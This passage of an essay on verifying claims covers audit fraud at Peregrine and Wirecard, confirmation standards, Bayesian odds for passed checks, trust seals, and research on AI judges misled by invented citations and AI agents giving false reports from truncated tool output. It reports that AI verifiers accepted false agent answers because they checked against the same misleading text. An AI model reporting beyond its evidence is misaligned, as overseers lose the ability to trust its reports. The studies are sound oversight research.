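In June 2012 the NFA began another examination and told Peregrine that it would now obtain confirmations through a website that verified that the person answering worked for the bank. Peregrine had to authorise this first. Wasendorf received the request at the beginning of July and gave authorisation on Sunday 8 July. He attempted suicide the next day, leaving the signed statement.

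That day the NFA told Peregrine's staff to go to the bank and bring its manager into a conference call. Peregrine had just reported holding about $380 million of customer money, slightly more than half of it at U.S. Bank. The manager said the account contained about $5 million. Even this answer came through the company's own staff, but it was believable because it was so damaging to the company. On 10 July Peregrine filed for bankruptcy. It had more than 24,000 customers, and most of their money was gone. Wasendorf pleaded guilty, and in January 2013 a court sentenced him to 50 years in prison and ordered him to repay more than $215 million.

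The electronic system therefore helped expose the fraud mainly through the threat of detection. Fox believes Wasendorf knew he was finished once he agreed to use it, and the timing supports this. But Fox was selling the service, and the NFA first learned the true balance that week from a bank manager on the telephone.

### Whose reputation Wasendorf used

The confirmations that Wasendorf returned were counterfeit, because U.S. Bank never wrote them. In the Dell case, by contrast, Dell itself sent the email after the fraudster put his telephone number into its order system. Wasendorf's audit is harder to classify. A licensed accountant carried it out and certified the accounts, so it was not counterfeit, but her conclusion was wrong, so it was not a fully genuine check either.

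Wasendorf exploited the trust that people place in an audit. Customers who read the certified accounts had never seen a bank confirmation, and relied on an independent accountant having asked for one. Wasendorf impersonated the bank, much as the Peruvian loan site did, but his task was easier because the account existed. The bank had written two real letters acknowledging that it held customers' money, so he needed to falsify only the amount and the address.

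### Wirecard's trustee

The German payment company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after it announced that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard* gives the missing sum as €1.7 billion. A trustee supposedly held the money in bank accounts, and Wirecard's auditor, EY, had relied on documents from that trustee.

At Peregrine the auditor wrote to the wrong address, but at Wirecard the main problem was that the auditor relied on a trustee. A trustee's letter is at best the trustee's own statement about what a bank holds. Even if the auditor gets the address right and the reply arrives unopened, the trustee may be lying or may have been deceived, so the auditor has to get an answer from the bank to learn whether the money is there.

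Knauth (2026) reports in *Wirecard-Skandal* that EY approved Wirecard's accounts for 2014 to 2018 and refused only for 2019. The criminal court in Munich has not yet decided who was responsible. It plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, after more than four years of trial, though the verdict may be delayed again. Nobody at the trial disputes that the accounts were false. The former chief executive, Markus Braun, says that he knew nothing and that others, led by the sales director Jan Marsalek, diverted the money. Marsalek disappeared in 2020. Another defendant, Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran the Dubai business, has largely confirmed the prosecution's account, in which much of the revenue and profit never existed. Ostfriesen-Zeitung reports that the judges have repeatedly made clear they do not believe Braun.

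Investors are mainly pursuing EY, because it can still pay. Their claims against Wirecard rank behind those of ordinary creditors, according to Reiter and Kleinmann (2026) in *No money for Wirecard shareholders from insolvency estate*. In February 2025 Bavaria's highest court ruled that investors could not bring claims against EY in a model case, a procedure that settles common questions for many investors at once. The procedure covers false information given to the capital market, and the court reasoned that Wirecard's management, not EY, had published the accounts together with EY's opinion. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has upheld that decision, as Knauth reported in October 2026.

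After the ruling, investors can still sue EY separately for breaching its duties as an auditor, and their lawyers want to resume cases that courts had suspended. A bank that lent money to Wirecard is also suing over the audit opinions (Glade Michel Wirtz, *Zum Anwendungsbereich des KapMuG*, 2026). The courts in these cases will have to consider what a competent auditor should have done to verify the money.

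### What the standards require

AS 2310 took effect long after both frauds, for audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. It requires the auditor to choose which items to confirm, and to send requests and receive replies directly. The auditor must also choose a person who knows the answer, consider any information suggesting that this person is biased, and determine that the address is correct. If the reply goes to the company first, the auditor must ask for it again, and an oral answer alone does not count as a response.

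For cash held by a third party, the auditor must either obtain a confirmation or look directly at records kept by a knowledgeable outside source. The international standard, ISA 505, requires auditors to control their confirmation requests and make sure the requests are properly addressed.

The earlier version of AS 2310 already required auditors to maintain control over confirmations. But the PCAOB kept finding problems with confirmations during inspections, and a filing with the SEC mentions enforcement cases in which auditors had failed to maintain control. Auditors may be tempted to let a client help, because the client knows which branch to write to and can save them an hour of work. At Peregrine, that help let Wasendorf choose who would answer the auditor's request.

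The standard also lists signs that somebody may have intercepted or altered a reply. The reply may come from a different address than the one on the request, lack a signature, or contain nothing showing that it answers the auditor's letter. These signs can catch a careless forger, but Wasendorf's replies would probably have shown none of them. They came from the address on the request, which was his, and were signed and on the auditor's own form. A blank form would not have stopped him either, since he knew what balance the auditor expected.

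Veraja-Snelling was comparing the reply with expectations that Wasendorf knew and could meet, however closely she examined it. If she had found the branch's address herself, he would have had to intercept the bank's post or persuade one of its employees to lie. The relying party must therefore choose whom to ask and find the address independently, as well as post the letter. For the same reason, an overseer who can run a test should do so rather than rely on an AI agent's report of it. These precautions would have defeated Wasendorf's post office box, but they can fail against a fraudster who relays answers from a genuine machine.

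### Does electronic confirmation only move the trust?

In an electronic confirmation, the auditor and the bank both log in to a service that has verified who they are and carries the request and the reply. The company under audit no longer supplies the bank's address. But the auditor now has to trust the service, and still has to trust whoever answers at the bank.

Bloxham (2012), in *Preventing a Peregrine repeat for less than a dollar a day*, supported online confirmation but took its risks seriously. One company, Fox's Confirmation.com, dominated the market, and 25 banks accepted requests only through it. No regulator formally supervised the company, and a hacker might have been able to interfere with the confirmations of many companies at once. According to The Trusted Professional, the PCAOB acknowledged in 2022 that some parties still reply only through a particular service, and warned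 auditors to establish that they can rely on its controls.

Under AS 2310, the auditor must now understand how the service prevents interception and alteration, determine that these controls work, and check whether the company under audit could override them, for instance because it owns part of the service. If the company could, the auditor must not use the service. The auditor is still trusting a business, but one that the suspect did not choose and cannot easily influence. Wasendorf could rent a post office box by himself, but to defeat the electronic service he would have had to break into it, steal a banker's login or recruit someone with access.

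The second objection is stronger, because a bank employee whose identity has been verified can still lie. A corrupt banker can log in with real credentials and enter a false balance, and the auditor will receive an answer more convincing than any forgery. Under AS 2310, auditors are to take into account any bias they know about, but they will often have no way to discover it.

Peregrine gives this objection only limited support. The bank employee told Wasendorf about the NFA's request, according to the CFTC, but she gave the NFA the right figure. Insurance Journal (2012) quotes the bank's denial that any employee had committed misconduct. The bank did accommodate Wasendorf, though. The complaint says that, at his request, the bank's computer system carried a note that "no account balance confirmations" were authorised for the account and that other inquiries had to go to two named employees.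 If the NFA had called, the bank might have refused to confirm the balance, but a refusal would at least have been suspicious instead of reassuring, as the forged letter was.

Even a correct balance shows only how much was in the account on one day, not whether the broker was using the account properly. Between June 2008 and July 2012, Wasendorf moved about $36 million from the account to people and businesses that were not customers. An honest confirmation would have revealed the shortfall but not these withdrawals. The CFTC's *Federal Court Orders U.S. Bank National Association to Pay $18 Million* (2015) reports that none of the bank employees responsible for the account understood that it was protected and held customers' money. The bank agreed to pay $18 million for the customers.

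After the collapse, the NFA proposed that brokers give their regulators permanent view-only access to the accounts holding customers' money. Regulators could then check a balance on any day without asking the broker or the bank, and compare it with the broker's daily report. No employee would have to fill in a form, and a fraudster would get no warning of a check. But regulators would have to open the bank's site themselves, because Wasendorf also forged printouts of online statements, which regulators accepted without question.

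Auditors can also look for evidence that does not come from the bank. RCM Alternatives reports that Peregrine lost more than $12 million between 2000 and 2011, while Wasendorf put more than $69 million of supposedly personal money into it. The firm's records of interest earned were also highly suspect. Even without the bank's address, an auditor could have asked where the owner of a loss-making broker had found $69 million.

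## How much a passed check should change belief

Wasendorf forged a bank letter much like the one Peregrine's auditor would have received if the firm had been honest. In hindsight, the letter was therefore almost no evidence that the money was there. Probability theory has a rule for how far a passed check should change the relying party's belief.

### The odds rule

The rule works with odds. If 80% of claimants are honest, the odds of honesty are 4 to 1. After a claimant passes a check, the new odds are:

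odds of honesty after a pass = odds before × P(pass if honest) / P(pass if deceptive)

P(pass if honest) is the share of honest claimants who pass, and P(pass if deceptive) is the share of deceptive claimants who do. Statisticians call the fraction a likelihood ratio, and the rule is a form of Bayes' theorem. A ratio above 1 should raise belief and a ratio below 1 should lower it. Even if honest claimants nearly always pass, a pass is weak evidence of honesty when deceivers pass almost as often.

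In a hypothetical market of 1,000 online sellers, 800 are honest and 200 are deceptive. They face a check about as easy as filling in FinCEN's form, which 99% of the honest sellers and 95% of the deceptive ones pass. Of the 982 sellers who pass, 792 are honest and 190 are deceptive, so a pass raises a buyer's belief that a seller is honest from 80% to only 80.7%. The rule gives the same result, since 4 × 0.99 / 0.95 gives odds of about 4.17 to 1.

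A failed check would have changed belief far more than a passed one, just as a missing entry in FinCEN's register changes it more than a listing does. Eight honest sellers and 10 deceptive ones fail, so the chance that a seller who fails is honest drops from 80% to 44%.

Suppose another buyer sees the same pass but assumes that honest sellers are ten times as likely to pass as deceivers. His odds that the seller is honest rise to 40 to 1, or 97.6%. His arithmetic is correct, but because his ratio is wrong, he expects about 24 deceivers among every 1,000 sellers who pass, when there are 193. The excavator seller profits when buyers overestimate the ratio in this way.

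Passing a check can even be evidence that a seller is dishonest. Suppose that 30% of honest sellers and 60% of deceptive ones display a seal of approval on their websites. This could happen if well-known shops see no need to pay for a seal while dubious ones want it. Among 800 honest sellers and 200 deceptive ones, 240 honest sellers and 120 deceptive ones would then display the seal, so seeing it should lower the belief that a seller is honest from 80% to 66.7%. Of the sellers without the seal, 87.5% are honest.

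These figures are invented, and a real buyer rarely knows how many deceivers pass a check. He can still ask how difficult or expensive it would be for a dishonest seller to pass. He should also consider who suggested the check. A deceiver will suggest one he knows he can pass, so when the seller proposes looking up his company number, the buyer should assume that nearly every deceiver who makes this offer would pass. The buyer should give more weight to a check he chose himself, such as asking to see the excavator.

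### Two passes with the same weakness

If two checks are independent, their likelihood ratios can be multiplied. Suppose all 800 honest sellers pass a check but only 40 of 200 deceivers do. Of the sellers who pass, 95.2% are honest. If all the honest sellers also pass a second check but only 8 of the 40 remaining deceivers do, the honest share rises to 99.0%.

But the 40 deceivers may have passed the first check, a search of the company register, because they own real companies. In the second check, a bank is asked whether the account number belongs to the named company. In that case all 40 would pass again, and belief should stay at 95.2%. The value of a further check therefore depends on how many of the deceivers who passed the earlier one would fail it.

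The Dell email passed both DKIM and DMARC, but the DMARC result depended on the DKIM signature, so passing DMARC added no further evidence. Peregrine's bank statements agreed with its bank confirmations because Wasendorf had forged both. In many cases two checks overlap only partly, and passing the second then adds some evidence, but less than passing the first.

### Websites with trust seals

A real case close to the seal example is TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices and let them display its seal. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, examined about half a million of the most visited websites. He judged their conduct by ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software entered a fresh email address in each site's forms and counted the junk mail that followed. The software also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned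 for spyware.

Of the 924 sites with TRUSTe certification, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 13,148 (2.5%) of the 528,457 sites without it. A trustworthy site was therefore only about 0.45 times as likely as an untrustworthy one to be certified, slightly worse than the ratio of 0.5 in the invented example. The odds that a site was trustworthy were 39 to 1 across all sites and about 17 to 1 among certified ones. Most certified sites were still trustworthy, but a visitor should have trusted them slightly less because of the seal.

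Economists call this adverse selection, meaning that a scheme attracts worse-than-average applicants. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and domain type, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or email forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

Edelman blames TRUSTe's lax standards. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves, and was paid for each certificate it issued but not for refusals. It had revoked two certificates in ten years, and had concluded that none of 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a member to change anything. In a blog post, Edelman (2006) explained that a dubious site would want the seal because visitors have already seen it on dozens of sites that turned out to be legitimate. The reputation that honest members gave the seal also took time to fade. None of the 61 sites certified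 in July 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006, although he had to judge the older lists by how the sites behaved later.

BBBOnLine's competing privacy seal seemed to do better. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, which gives a ratio of about 2.4 in the seal's favour. But three sites are too few to rule out chance, and among sites with downloads or forms, Edelman's estimate for this seal is negative. The stricter process was also slow, and BBBOnLine later closed the programme to new applicants.

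TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every site it certified had to change something first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes wrongly rated sites as untrustworthy. Edelman had named four bad members. TRUSTe answered that two had left the programme, that a third was on its list only because of a database error, and that it would require the fourth to submit its software to a new certification scheme.

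The objection to SiteAdvisor is fair if the question is whether members obeyed TRUSTe's rules, since a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking them. But visitors probably didn't know the rules, and a seal that permits such conduct covers less than the word "trust" suggests. The 12% figure is little help without knowing whether the rejected applicants were the dishonest ones. Database errors could explain the result only if about 28 of the 50 bad sites had never been certified. Edelman did serve on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed.

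Later events supported his criticism of TRUSTe's procedures. *Why So Skeptical?* (Lins, Greulich and colleagues, 2024) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission fined TRUSTe $200,000 for letting more than 1,000 websites display the seal without adequately assessing them.

### Whether people notice and understand the signals

A signal cannot mislead people who do not notice it. In January 2019, Chrome still displayed company names for sites with extended validation certificates. Google hid the names from 1% of users and compared them with another 1% who still saw them. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) reports data from millions of users in each group. People submitted forms at almost the same rate with the name (43.45% of visits) and without it (43.49%), and were about equally willing to let Chrome fill in their card details. The one clear difference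 was that people opened the site information panel more often when the name was shown, perhaps by accident, because the name made the button larger.

The same researchers also asked 1,242 people in the United States and Britain how comfortable they would feel logging in to PayPal or HSBC. Some saw a screenshot that gave the company's country code as Mexico's, Russia's or Brazil's. This imitated a fraudster who registers a company under a famous name in another country, much as Carroll registered the name Stripe in another state. No more than 8% of any group remarked on the code, and it made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt.

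Together these results are good evidence that the company name did little to protect people. They are weaker evidence about whether the name could mislead them, because the Chrome experiment removed it from legitimate sites but did not add it to fraudulent ones.

More people notice the padlock, which used to show that a connection was encrypted. In *It builds trust with the customers*, Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark (2022) showed 1,880 American Chrome users a picture of an unfamiliar online shop. With a padlock in the address bar, 74% said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 53% with a neutral icon of two sliders and 50% with no icon.

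Nearly all of that difference came from people who mentioned the icon when explaining their judgement. Among them, 89% would continue with the padlock and 17% without it. Among those who did not mention it, 63% would continue with the padlock and 61% without it. The survey had asked everyone to assess the shop's security, so even fewer people may look at the icon when just shopping.

At the time, almost every honest shop had a padlock, so its absence was a failed check and a sensible reason to stop. The experiment can't separate alarm at a missing padlock from any false reassurance that the padlock gave, so it doesn't show that the padlock fooled the people who reacted to it.

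The answers about what the padlock means are clearer evidence of a mistake. Only 11% of participants thought it meant just that the connection was secure. Another 59% thought it meant this and other protections, and 30% thought it meant only other protections. About half thought it meant that entering data on the site was safe. Among people who noticed the padlock, those who misunderstood it were more likely to call the shop trustworthy than those who understood it (88%, against 75%).

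Other surveys suggest the same. In one published by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, 63% of 463 respondents thought they knew what Chrome's padlock meant, but only 7% were right. In *Through the Frosted Glass* (2014), a screenshot of a genuine page scored 0.71 with participants when it had a padlock and 0.48 when the researchers removed it.

It is less certain that these beliefs change what people do when they don't know they are in a study. In *The Impact of Secure Transport Protocols on Phishing Efficacy*, Ma, Reynolds and colleagues sent imitation phishing emails to 266 staff in a university's IT organisation. Of those who opened the email, 72% followed a link that began with "https" and 60% followed one that began with "http". The shares who then entered a password were similar, at 58% and 56%. The study was too small to settle whether encryption affected clicks. If it made no difference, chance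 alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six.

People may also become sceptical of a signal. In an online experiment with 757 participants, Lins and colleagues found that people doubted a web seal more when the seal seemed unreliable or the organisation behind it lacked credibility. Those who doubted it suspected the website of trying to manipulate them, trusted it less and felt less protected. Lower trust is appropriate for a seal like TRUSTe's, but distrust of seals in general would also hurt a business whose seal was hard to earn. Visitors have to look up what a seal requires to tell which kind it is, and few shoppers in the backpack experiment even clicked on a trust badge.

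### Trust that passes from a known organisation to an unknown one

An unknown business can benefit from a famous name even when nobody misreads a check. In an experiment by Stewart (2003), a link from one website to another made people more likely to think that the two organisations did business together and were similar. People who thought so also trusted the link's destination more. In the same study, a picture of a building on a shop's website made people more willing to buy from it, presumably because it suggested a physical store.

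A link between a site and a trusted company is sometimes a good reason to trust the site. A bank chooses which insurers its website links to, and it would probably not choose a known fraudster. But anyone can link to the bank from their own site without asking. In the odds rule, the bank's link to the insurer may have a ratio well above 1, while the insurer's link to the bank has a ratio close to 1. The Google sign-in on the AI subscription sites was mostly like the insurer's link, since the sites had sent their visitors to Google. A picture of a building is even weaker evidence, because a fraudster can copy one in seconds.

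### AI judges and signs of authority

AI developers use AI models to grade other models' answers, both to test those models and to produce training data. These AI judges are relying parties too, and they may be unable to open the sources an answer cites. A reference that a judge can't open should count for very little, because a model can write a plausible reference as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one.

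Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested three judges on 500 pairs of answers to factual questions. The correct answer in each pair was plain. The wrong one had invented citations, names of institutions and scholarly jargon. A judge that guessed would choose correctly half the time. The researchers also tried warning the judges about false signs of authority beforehand, and asking each judge to review its own verdict for bias afterwards. The judges chose the correct answer this often:

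| Judge | Ordinary instructions | Warned beforehand | Reviewed its own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B (Google) | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Claude seems to have known most of the answers but been misled by the citations. In another test from the same collection of questions, it chose correctly 99% of the time, even though the wrong answers were assertive and the correct ones hesitant.

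Claude's review of its own verdicts shows how two checks can share a weakness. The review corrected only 28 of the 106 choices that Claude had first got wrong, while the advance warning corrected 62. In a typical failure, Claude recognised during the review that the citation was invented and the claim false, but still judged its verdict unbiased because the wrong answer was relevant to the question. A user has good reason to trust a verdict because it passed a review only if the review usually overturns wrong verdicts.

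These citations were counterfeit, but real ones can also sway a judge that doesn't read them. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared researchers with four AI judges on 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. Only the researchers could open the cited papers. When an answer's citations were one standard deviation more varied than its rival's, the AI judges were 5 to 7.5 percentage points more likely to prefer it, while the researchers were only 1.8 points more likely to. These are correlations, so something else about the answers may explain part of the difference.

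In a smaller set of 169 pairs, the human experts marked down answers whose citations did not match the reference list, while the AI judges showed no clear sign of doing so. Hou and colleagues then deliberately damaged the reference lists. False publication years or scrambled titles made the judges 6 to 20 points less likely to prefer an answer. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title linked to a different paper, reduced that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points. This damage had the least effect on the judges, even though every link would have misled someone trying to verify the answer. The judges also penalised ordinary wrong years more than years in the future, which are plainly impossible. They evidently responded to the references, but not in proportion to how wrong they were.

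Even a one-word label can influence an AI model's verdict on an answer. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) labelled answers as the work of an expert, a human, an AI model or an unknown author. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the answers in that order, and did not acknowledge the label's influence in their explanations. Such a label could be useful evidence if someone independent had confirmed it, but it should not affect the mark if whoever submits the answer can write it.

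However, citations don't always make AI models more likely to accept false claims. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested seven models on single claims instead of having them choose between answers. The claims were true or false and came with a real citation, an invented one or none. When a false claim had an invented citation, three models' error rates were up to 14 percentage points lower than with no citation, as if the citation had counted against the claim. Three other models' error rates were up to about 5 points higher, and one model's barely changed. The prestige of the journal made no consistent difference.

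When a claim was true, adding an invented citation increased errors in all seven models, by 3 to 22 points. A model that treats a citation as suspect may therefore reject the claim along with it. That is a mistake too, because a bad citation removes one reason to believe a claim but doesn't show that the claim is false. The exact figures are uncertain because another AI model marked the responses. However, that model had the correct answers, and its marks mostly matched those of human markers on a sample of 1,500.

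Hou and colleagues suggest giving AI judges tools to open the documents that an answer cites. This would expose most invented references, so a citation that passes this check would be better evidence. But a judge that only confirms that a paper exists would still accept a real paper that does not support the answer.

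## How true tool results can support an AI agent's false claims

If AI judges get tools to open cited documents, as Hou and colleagues suggest, their verdicts will depend on what those tools return. AI agents already depend on tools for much of what they report. An agent can read a database only by sending a request to software (a tool call) and receiving text in return (the tool output). Even when that text is accurate, the agent and whoever reads its report may conclude something false from it.

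### From the search to the report

Suppose a company that makes electric scooters asks an agent whether any customer has ever reported brake failure on its K4 model. The answer reaches the company in five steps:

1. The agent chooses a tool, the search function of the complaints database, and a query, "brake failure".
2. The database holds 2,300 complaints about brake failure, covering all the company's models. The tool returns the newest 100, because a programmer once set that limit.
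3. Software called a formatter turns the results into text. It prints "Found 100 records" and lists them.
4. The agent reads the list. None of the 100 complaints concerns the K4, which the company stopped selling two years ago. The agent writes: "No matching records. No customer has reported brake failure on the K4."
5. The overseer, here a manager who judges the agent's work, reads this summary. She is careful and opens the log as well, where she finds a real search, 100 real complaints and no K4.

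The K4 complaints are among the 2,200 that the tool left out. The agent ran a genuine check and invented nothing in the log, but its report is false.

The five questions from the excavator example help find the gap. The search returned only the newest 100 complaints containing the words "brake failure". Even without the limit, it would have missed a customer who wrote that her scooter "wouldn't stop". Customers wrote the complaints, but a programmer wrote "Found 100 records", probably long before anyone asked about the K4. The subject of the search was one database, which may not include complaints made to shops. As for the channel, the agent chose the query and wrote the summary. The manager opens the log so that she doesn't have to rely on the summary, but she still relies on the agent's query and the formatter's wording. Finally, she concludes that no customer has ever complained, but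 only a search of all the K4 records could support that.

Such limits are normal. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines 171,264 conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The chatbots' search tools returned few results per query, with averages ranging from about 5 for DeepSeek to 14 for ChatGPT. Reddit and YouTube were prominent in the results that ChatGPT and Grok received but absent from Claude's. Claude may therefore find no complaints about a product because its search tool doesn't return pages from the sites where people complain.

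The agents also shortened the users' questions when they searched. Nearly 80% of the users' messages had more than 20 terms, while almost all of the search queries had fewer than 10 to 15. Shortening a question can leave out a condition that mattered to the user, though the agents' later queries tended to become more specific about dates, places and names.

In deep research systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations, information may pass through several agents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared each agent's output with its input. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the agent that turned search results into notes made a mistake in 71% of the sampled sentences. These mistakes included unsupported statements and missing or incomplete citations. The agent that put the report together introduced about 85% of the errors in the final reports,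 and roughly 31% of that agent's errors were statements that its input did not support. An AI model classified the errors, and its labels matched human annotators' labels for 76% of 50 sampled sentences.

This method can find an error if the correct information was in the text an agent received. It would not help the scooter company, because the number 2,300 never appeared in any text the agent or the manager could read.

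### Tool output that leaves something out

A real research assistant had this problem. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, a study from October 2026, describes a system that the Pilsudski Institute in New York uses to search an archive of 17,807 digitised documents. Its tools fetched the right data, but the text they gave the agents was misleading:

- *Totals.* A search by date returned at most 20 documents and began "Found 20 document(s)". For the year 1920, the archive had 4,772.
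- *Search coverage.* A search within a document read only the first million characters of each field. When it found nothing, it printed "Searched the FULL text". In one transcript, the search term first appeared 72 characters past the limit.
- *Estimates.* The same tool estimated which page a match was on. A draft of its text gave the estimate as a definite page number, but a reviewer caught this before release.
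- *Identifiers.* Documents and page scans had separate numbering systems, and the text did not say which one a number belonged to. All but two of the document numbers were also valid scan numbers. An agent that used a document's number to fetch a scan would therefore get a real scan of something else, with no error message. One agent gave a user such a reference.

The statement about the full text was simply false. The others mostly left out something that the reader needed.

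Jeffries built 40 test cases, ten for each problem, and wrote two versions of the tool output for each. One had the misleading wording and the other supplied the missing facts. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question five times with each version, for 1,200 answers in total. Two AI models graded the answers against a list of claims that the evidence did not justify, and a human settled their disagreements. The main results leave out eight cases that Jeffries used to improve the grading instructions.

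Jeffries separately tested AI verifiers, which are models that check an agent's answer against the tool output. For each case, Jeffries wrote one false answer and asked three verifiers whether the output supported it. The false answer stayed the same while the wording of the output changed.

| Problem | Agents' answers with unjustified claims: misleading wording | Repaired wording | Verifiers accepting the false answer: misleading wording | Repaired wording |
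|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search coverage | 100% | 8% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Totals | 62% | 0% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Estimates | 100% | 20% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Identifiers | 100% | 94% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

When the wording was misleading, the verifiers accepted the false answers about coverage, totals and estimates 90 times out of 90, but they rejected them all 90 times once the wording was corrected. They also accepted 92% to 95% of the false answers that the agents themselves had written on these subjects under the misleading wording.

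Nobody in this study was lying. The programmers had no reason to hide 4,752 documents from their users, and in a similar search tool the formatter never received the total, so it couldn't print it. The agents drew conclusions from what they read. The verifiers checked those conclusions against the same text, so their agreement added almost no evidence. The agent that reported 20 documents had no way of knowing there were more to find, but someone who learned only that the archive held 4,772 might suspect it of hiding its failure to look further.

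The verifiers were also partly right, because output showing that the tool searched the full text does support the answer that a word is absent. But they accepted totals too readily, since "Found 20 document(s)" doesn't mean there are only 20.

Jeffries then tested whether giving verifiers the facts missing from the tool output would help, using 46 false answers that agents had written about coverage and totals. Verifiers who saw only the tool output accepted 96% of the answers when asked whether they were supported and 98% when asked whether they were correct. Verifiers who also had the missing facts still accepted 61% when asked about support, perhaps because they took the question to concern the output alone, but accepted none when asked about correctness. An overseer therefore needs to know what the tool left out and to ask whether the answer is true, not just whether the tool output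 supports it.

The repaired wording added instructions as well as facts, and some of the improvement may come from the instructions. In one case, the new wording barred the agent from telling the user that a word was absent, which the misleading version had explicitly allowed. The agents also saw only one tool output and could not search again, although they could in the real system. Jeffries chose the cases because they contained known problems, so the percentages do not measure how often agents are misled in practice.

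Labelling the identifiers hardly helped. Users asked for a scan number, which the output did not contain. Even when the output labelled the document number as a document number, only 7 of 120 answers said that the scan number was missing. Jeffries concludes that software has to enforce the distinction between the two, for instance by rejecting a document number where a scan number belongs.

Jeffries gave two coding agents a short prompt for finding misleading formatters, and they found twelve more in the archive's own system. In OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent system, the prompt uncovered a problem close to the scooter example: a tool searched only recent messages but reported older ones as "not found". OpenClaw's maintainers accepted a correction.

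### Real sources that do not support the claim

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) examined the citations that 14 AI models gave when answering research questions. It tested whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the specific claim. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, nearly every link worked and 94% of the pages were on topic, but only 48% supported the claim. Across the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the share that supported the claim ranged from 39% to 77%. A reader who opens a link and sees a page on the right topic may therefore stop checking too early.

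These figures may be somewhat too low because Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some the model may not have meant it to support. They also used an AI judge to decide whether the pages supported the claims, although people had reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions to calibrate it.

More searching made citations less likely to support their claims. When GPT-5.4 could make two tool calls, 79% of its citations supported the claim, compared with 17% when it could make 150. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. At every setting, more than 92% of the links worked and more than 92% of the pages were on topic. For these two models, an overseer would have been wrong to trust a report more because it drew on many searches, though doing so might seem reasonable.

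*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit, found similar problems when it put 303 questions to public AI search and research services in August 2025. The cited source supported the sentence in 79% of citations from GPT-5's deep research mode, but in only 31% from its ordinary web search. These figures rely on an AI judge, whose ratings correlated only moderately with those of human annotators (0.62). The two studies used different questions and methods, so comparing them cannot show whether citations improved between 2025 and 2026.

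Google's search summaries seem to do better, at least by a looser measure. In *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, Petrova (2026) reports an analysis in which about one claim in nine had no support in the cited sources.

Invented sources are a much smaller problem. In the chatbot conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, only 1% to 2% of the cited web addresses were fabricated. But of all claims, including those with no citation beside them, only 30% to 46% were supported by a citation placed directly after them. Because uncited claims are included, we can't compare this range directly with the figures above.

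A claim can also be true even if its citation doesn't support it. Many of the remaining claims were supported by another citation in the same answer, or by a page the chatbot had found but not cited. In these cases the chatbot had evidence but cited the wrong page for the claim. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any page the search had returned, and these were less accurate on average. Claims with no tool result behind them are a separate issue in how agents report their work.

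A wrong citation can matter even when the answer is right. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes chemistry agents that planned correct syntheses but attributed the reaction conditions to papers on reactions with different catalysts or starting materials. A chemist adapting the procedure would look for guidance in a paper about a different reaction.

Software can catch many of these errors if it reads the source. *ScientistCrew* (2026) planted citations to the wrong papers in a manuscript, and an AI auditor found all of them in three separate runs, with no false alarms on the untouched citations. But planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. *GANDR* (2026), which concerns legal answers, tested an auditor on 148 statements that human annotators had also assessed. The auditor caught about seven in eight of the claims the annotators questioned, and about one in five of its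 warnings was unnecessary.

*GANDR* also mentions that an agent may have no source to cite when it claims that something does not exist. If it reports "no matching records", it can only cite its search, and the overseer has to judge whether the search was thorough enough.

### Quotations that software has matched

Quoting a source word for word can make a citation easier to check. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) introduced GopherCite, a model that answered questions with quotations from web pages or other documents. Its software made sure that the quoted words appeared in the source. Human raters judged its answers plausible and supported by the quotation for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of questions that called for longer explanations.

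A real quotation can support a false answer. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the advertising slogan. The software had confirmed that the words were on the page, but not that the page was a sensible source for the answer.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two AI models read a story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judges could not read the story, but software marked which of the debaters' quotations came from it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

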